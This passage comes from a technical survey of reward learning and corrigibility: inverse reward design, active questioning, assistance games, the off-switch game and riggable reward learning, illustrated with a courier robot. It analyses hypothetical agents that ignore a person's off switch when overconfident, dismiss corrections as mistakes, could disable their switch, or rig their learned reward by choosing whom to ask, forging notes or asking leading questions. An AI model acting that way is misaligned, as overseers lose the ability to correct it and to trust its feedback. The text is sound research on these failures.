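The average is over the behaviour that the written reward produces in the situations the designer considered, and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards.

Suppose the designer considered a map with only a path and a lawn, and could write either *w* = 1, which makes the robot cross the lawn, or *w* = 6, which makes it take the path. The designer wrote 6, in effect choosing the path. If β is 1, this choice gives the same evidence as seeing one walker take the path, so the probability that the intended *w* is 9 rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

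The written reward provides no evidence about the penalty for entering a greenhouse, because the map had no greenhouses and the robot would have behaved the same way whatever the penalty was. If the robot initially assigned a 95 percent probability to a penalty of 0 and a 5 percent probability to a penalty of 50 minutes, those probabilities stay the same. The greenhouse route takes 1 minute, and the average penalty of 2.5 minutes brings the total to 3.5 minutes. A risk-neutral robot would therefore take that route, while a robot that plans for the worst case would keep to the path.

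The full calculation is difficult because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every possible written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of written rewards. The other computes how the robot would behave under the actual written reward, then runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

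They tested both on Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, which the designer had not considered. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the written reward gave that feature an arbitrary weight. In a harder version, the robot had no such feature and saw each square as a list of 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains. Because the examples included no lava, the formula gave lava arbitrary scores.

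A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into lava. Robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered it less often, even when they had no feature for lava, because many rewards that fitted the designer's map equally well gave lava a low score. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then assigned rewards to the labels. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, and the robot found it harder to infer which rewards were plausible.

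The method also helped against a simple kind of reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed on the designer's map, but on the test map one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The designer's map gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

### What caution costs

Worst-case planning can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point for each candidate reward. Adding the same constant to one candidate's reward for every option never changes which option is best under that candidate, but adding different constants to different candidates can change the worst case. The table shows the courier's options when *w* is either 1 or 9.

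| Zero point | Worst case for the path | Worst case for the lawn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay or damage | −5 | −11 | Path |
| A trip by the path | 0 | −6 | Path |
| A trip across the lawn | −2 | 0 | Lawn |

In the last row, the lawn looks safe because every candidate gives it a score of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results with the average features of the behaviour on the designer's map, probably because the test maps were similar. Minimising the largest regret avoids the need to choose a zero point, because regret compares each option with the best one under the same candidate. The largest regret is 2 for the path and 6 for the lawn, so the robot takes the path.

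A planner can also apply the worst case to a whole route or to each step separately. Suppose a route crosses a flower bed and a vegetable bed. One candidate reward puts a penalty of 10 on flowers alone, and another puts it on vegetables alone. The route's penalty is 10 under either candidate, but a planner that takes the worst case at each step counts 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still found the step-by-step method more reliable, because they had only a sample of candidates and planning for whole routes worked only if a single sampled reward penalised every dangerous terrain.

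Adding candidate rewards makes a worst-case robot more cautious, even if the additions are very unlikely. In the example with two walkers, the robot loses an average of 1.8 minutes per trip by refusing to cross. With enough unfamiliar features, every route might be terrible under some candidate, and the robot's choice would then depend on the most extreme values the designer allowed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

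Narrowing the set is risky too, because the method can't protect against a harm that no candidate includes. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values probably could not represent the intended reward.

An agent can lose less performance to caution if it explores while keeping a safe way out. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that prepares a backup route and considers informative detours, rejecting any that would break its safety rules or exceed its cost budget. As the robot learns the unknown parameters, it can plan less conservatively. When the reward is unknown, though, the detour has to produce evidence about what people want, which often means asking them.

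### Choosing what to ask

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions to inverse reward design. The robot offers several candidate rewards, and a person picks the one that leads to the best behaviour on a training map. The robot chooses questions by expected information gain, the average reduction in its uncertainty about the intended reward. Liampas extended this to batches of new maps, so the robot could ask about features missing from the original map. The robot also planned cautiously while it was still learning the reward. In tests on 12-by-12 grids, this approach learned the intended reward faster and more accurately than the earlier method.

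A robot that maximises information gain can ask questions whose answers don't affect its decisions, such as whether *w* is 4 or 9. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) notes that it may also over-explore situations that it is unsure about but that are unlikely to reveal the person's goal.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study a learner that chooses starting states and asks an expert for a demonstration from each, and they show how badly a poor rule for choosing can fail. An earlier method chose the starting states from which the expert's actions would be hardest to predict. On a grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so a noisily rational expert acts at random there. The earlier method therefore kept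 requesting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful.

Bajgar and colleagues instead seek information about the learner's own mistakes. In each state, the learner's current choice may be right, slightly worse than some alternative, or seriously worse. Their method requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about which of these is true. On the jail grid, it found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting states, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited states had no regret after 50 single-action demonstrations, while methods aimed at learning the whole reward did worse. When every state on an 8-by-8 grid was an equally likely start, the new methods and one of the older ones performed about equally well.

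They also prove the first bound on the expected number of demonstrations a learner needs from a noisy expert to achieve small regret with high probability. The bound is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, a β of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for a regret below 0.1 with 90 percent probability.

A robot can also use what it knows about the gaps in earlier teaching to choose its questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot starts with demonstrations in which people attended to some features and neglected others. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks people to compare pairs of trajectories, which it chooses by information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty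 is about the neglected features, so the robot now asks about those.

In simulations with a robot arm, this method raised the reward by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions, compared with a standard method that treated all the demonstrations as equally reliable. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the method and telling people which feature the robot was unsure about each helped recover the intended reward, and doing both helped most. The experimenters told the robot which features had been neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could have found them itself.

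Explanations that direct people's attention to a neglected feature can become less useful as questioning continues. In simulation, their benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature, and another preferred to balance the features.

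Questions also differ in how much effort they take to answer. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes choosing the question with the most expected information per unit of effort, measured by response time, for example. The robot can use this to choose between questions, but not to decide whether any of them is worth asking.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) return to the value of information with REVOIR, a method that helps a language model decide whether to clarify an ambiguous request. The model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve its response, and subtracts a penalty for asking and answering. It asks a question only if asking still comes out better than responding immediately.

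On a benchmark of household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that used information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect, since models that reasoned longer tended to ask for less clarification.

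REVOIR asks less often when users can correct a bad response. The courier robot should do the same if the owners will call it back before it damages the grass. Suppose being called back wastes 1 minute. Setting off across the lawn then counts as 3 minutes if *w* is 1 and 6 if *w* is 9, an average of 4.5, so asking first is worthwhile only if it adds less than half a minute.

The method looks only one question ahead, so it would not ask the first of the lawn's two owners. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users, who answered according to fixed preferences.

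## When the person who knows the reward is part of the system

The robots described so far treat people as sources of evidence. But owners who know a robot is watching may behave differently. They might walk the long way round the lawn to show the robot what they want, or stop it when it heads for the grass. To plan for this, the robot has to model the person as a second decision-maker who responds to its choices.

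### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game for a person and a robot. Both act at each step, and the next state depends on both actions. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ, such as the courier's *w*. θ is drawn at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. Both players receive the same reward. Later papers call this an assistance game.

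The robot and the person share a reward, but the robot does not take on the person's wishes as its own. If the person wants coffee, the robot earns reward when the person gets coffee, not when the robot drinks some itself. The robot gets no separate reward for learning, and the person gets none for teaching, so they do so only when it raises the shared reward.

Games in which partners share a goal but hold different private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to planning over beliefs for a single agent. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The person follows the rule for the true θ, so their action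 is evidence about θ. With 100 states and 10 values of θ, the coordinator's problem has only 1,000 hidden states. The best policies depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The number of rules is still a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. A person with two actions has 1,024 possible rules when θ can take 10 values, and about 10³⁰ when it can take 100. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Its version of Bellman's equation also allows for people who are not perfectly rational.

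Using the best pair of policies requires the two players to coordinate perfectly in advance, but nobody can program the person. Engineers therefore often fix a model of the person's behaviour, treat the person as part of the dynamics, and look for the robot's best response.

### Why a person might teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators do the task as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing so is not always the best way to teach. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

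Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, bringing the total value to 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51, which is 4.08 higher.

In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The example proves that teaching can help, but the gain is small here, adding 0.27 to a total of 69 when averaged over all values of θ.

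Broader evidence came from a simulation in which a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time. The robot inferred the reward using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then started from a random square and acted alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator also tried to match the features the robot would expect of a route under the true reward, so it visited other good areas too. Across 500 random rewards, the robot had significantly less regret after the teaching demonstrations. It learned best when it assumed an intermediate β. With a very low β it learned nothing from the route, and with a very high β too many rewards predicted the same route. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment did not test whether people teach this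 way.

### Reading an action as a signal

A robot that ignores the possibility of teaching can make some goals impossible to convey. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top.

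Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20 percent. A person who wants the wide shape must start at the side, but a person who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of the wide shape only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33 percent, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top, the robot completes the tall shape by adding a block at the side. The person cannot get the wide shape whenever its initial probability is below a third, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

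Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person has thought about how a robot would interpret each move. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start by placing a block on top, because that would leave no doubt, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the wide shape. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. It does not yet handle actions that signal several goals at once, and they tested it only on computed versions of the block example.

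The robot's interpretation can also be wrong. Suppose 20 percent of people want the wide shape, and people who want the tall one start at the side half the time without thinking about the robot. The original robot then builds the right shape 80 percent of the time, but the robot that looks for signals does so only 60 percent of the time. If people do signal, the second robot is always right. In response to this kind of objection, Lazarski and Fisac point out that their robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. That control helps people who have learned the signal, but not first-time users.

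### Learning first or learning while acting

In reward learning, a system usually first estimates a reward from human feedback and then optimises it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy. The robot does not know which filling the person wants, but it can make the dough, which every pie needs, and leave the filling until the person is free to answer. It would have no reason to wait if it treated its current estimate of the reward as final.

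In another of their examples, the robot may find worms in the apples, and does not know whether the person wants wormy apples in the compost. It asks only if it finds worms. Suppose the courier robot could meet 20 kinds of unfamiliar obstacle, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing on a given trip. It would need 20 questions to ask about all of them beforehand, but an average of one per trip if it asks only about those it meets.

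*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer assistance games. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model that fools its raters gets a higher score. In an assistance game, the person's approval is only evidence about θ, and the robot's reward depends on θ itself.

### A building assistant

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A player sees the plan of a house, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Each correct change to a block earns a reward of 1, and each wrong change earns −1.

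Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and the shared reward also depended on what the player did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this reward could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from acting.

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. One neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, how good the situation is and which actions look promising. A tree search then uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. The table shows results from 1,000 episodes with a simulated player and unfamiliar houses.

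| Assistant | House completed | Player's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The search was useful mainly in training. Without it, the trained network did just as well.

The assistants' performance also depended on which simulated players they trained with. Players trained only to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and almost finished the houses in ten minutes, while real people completed 80 percent in that time. Assistants trained with these players did worst. Players trained by behavioural cloning on 18 recorded sessions from five people predicted actions well but completed only 41 percent in ten minutes. Combining the cloned players with planning raised this to 75 percent and produced the best assistants.

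Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero, an assistant trained with this combined model, on 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a network trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the participant broke a block or two, it often removed the other extra blocks.

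The study did not include an assistant trained on human preferences, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single move left or up. It therefore shows an advantage over imitation, not over reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant also learned only a best response to a fixed model of the player, not a solution to the full game in which both sides adapt.

### Guarantees when both sides learn

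*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler game in which the person and the assistant both adapt over T rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see the reward. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Even with 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion possible pairs.

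We can think of the assistant's policy as a menu with one response for each of the person's actions. The person picks the item that best fits their preference. Adding an item never makes the menu worse, and it helps less when the menu already has good items. Efficient algorithms for problems with this structure can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more for the assistant's problem, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same.

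To coordinate, the person's algorithm works out a joint plan and changes it rarely, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly. Together they achieve at least 63 percent of the benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4). If they share a code beforehand that links sequences of the person's actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 0.1 percent of the largest possible reward with the code and 3.2 percent without it.

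This guarantee covers an easier problem than the courier's, because the assistant observes its reward after each round. The person also has to follow the prescribed algorithm. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does.

### The off-switch game

A person can also help by stopping the robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would allow this. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. The person knows what the action is worth, but the robot does not. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6.

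| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +4 | If it is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the person. Let U be the value of the action. The theorem assumes that the robot wants only to maximise U for the person, and that a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that both signs are possible, and its advantage over the next-best choice is

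Δ = min{ P(U > 0) E(U | U > 0), P(U < 0) E(−U | U < 0) }

Here it equals the smaller of 0.5 × 4 and 0.5 × 6, which is 2. The reasoning is the same as for the value of a question, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive.

The person's decision has to depend on U. If the person tossed a coin, deferring would be worth −0.5 on average, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

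### When a robot stops deferring

Because people make mistakes and robots learn, the next table covers a range of probabilities that the action is worth +4. The last column gives the highest error rate at which the robot still does better by deferring to the person, if the person is equally likely to err in either direction.

| Probability of +4 | Best choice without the person | Deferring to a perfect person | Advantage of deferring | Highest error rate |
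|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 80% | 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 27% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

As the robot becomes more certain, it has less reason to defer. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a person who never makes a mistake. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

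Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second term is the loss that would result if the overrides were random.

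A robot can be right not to defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the toddler an off switch. A defender of the approach can therefore argue that a robot stops deferring only once it knows enough to act well.

This defence fails if the robot's confidence is mistaken. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the role of the prior explicit by letting Nature draw the action's value from a probability distribution. If the robot's prior leaves out the possibility of −6, the robot is certain of +4. If it also thinks the person errs 1 percent of the time, it values deferring at 3.96 and acting at 4, so it bypasses the person.

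A wrong model of people can have the same effect. Five walkers who thought the lawn was closed led the courier robot to odds of about 41,000 to 1 that *w* was 9. Suppose *w* is actually 1, and an owner tells the robot to cross. With β = 1, the robot calculates that this instruction is 356 times as likely if *w* is 1 as if it is 9, which still leaves odds of about 115 to 1 for *w* = 9. If the robot is free to disobey, it treats the instruction as a mistake and takes the path. People most need to correct a robot when its beliefs are wrong, but those beliefs can lead it to ignore the correction.

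A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants would be less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that a robot needs enough confidence to be effective but will be hard to correct if it has too much.

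They also acknowledge that the person is the only source of information in the model. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is worth +4 or −6, and then decide. That would be worth 2, as much as deferring to a perfect person and more than deferring to one who makes mistakes.

### Influencing what the agent learns

An agent may also be able to change the evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward while they optimise it. The paper describes the learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward after every possible history of actions and observations. Since the agent's actions are part of the history, they can affect which reward it learns.

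Suppose the courier robot must ask one of the lawn's owners for *w* and adopt the answer. It knows that Anna would say 1 and Ben would say 9. If it asks Anna, it can cross the lawn and count the trip as 3 minutes. If it asks Ben, the best it can do is 5 minutes by the path. So it asks Anna, even if reaching her takes an extra minute. It wastes that minute to get an easier reward, since asking Ben and then crossing would have been a minute better than asking Anna and then crossing, whatever *w* is.

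Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. To be unriggable, the process must give the same value of

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

for every policy π, where *h* is a complete history, and the same must hold from any point partway through. In the example, the expected *w* is 1 if the robot asks Anna and 9 if it asks Ben, so the process is riggable.

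Now suppose each owner is equally likely to say 1 or 9, independently of the other. The expected *w* is 5 whichever owner the robot asks, so the process is unriggable. But the robot can still influence it, because when the owners disagree, its choice of whom to ask decides the reward. If instead the owners always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same answer and the robot cannot change it.

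An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program should earn a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

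Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid where the agent is a child who learns which career to pursue by asking a parent. Money is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", a stethoscope is worth 1 if it is "doctor", and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct, but the standard agent adopts the first answer it hears from either parent. A counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if asked.

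| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each could say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both will say the same, but it could be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks over to hear an answer it can already predict, because its reward changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking and takes the money, because without an answer it gives each career equal weight. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

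To rule out such behaviour, the reward must depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Formally, the process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the possible worlds. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Conversely, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The equivalent process may be strange, however. For the two independent owners, one version sets *w* to −3 if both would say 1, to 13 if both would say 9, and to 5 if they would disagree. A robot with a *w* of −3 would treat damage to the grass as a benefit.

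Armstrong and colleagues propose using counterfactuals to make a learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can rig this process by writing the note itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward that the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, forging the note doesn't help. But the designers have to define precisely what counts as the person's answer, and the agent has to work out what would have happened without it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging can conflict with being able to correct the agent later.

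An assistance game meets their condition in theory, because θ is fixed before play begins and the person's actions are only evidence about it. This protection depends on the robot using the same model to predict people's answers and to interpret them. Suppose the courier robot has found that owners usually say yes to "You don't mind if I cross, do you?" If it still counts every yes as a sincere sign that *w* is low, it has a reason to keep asking the question that way.
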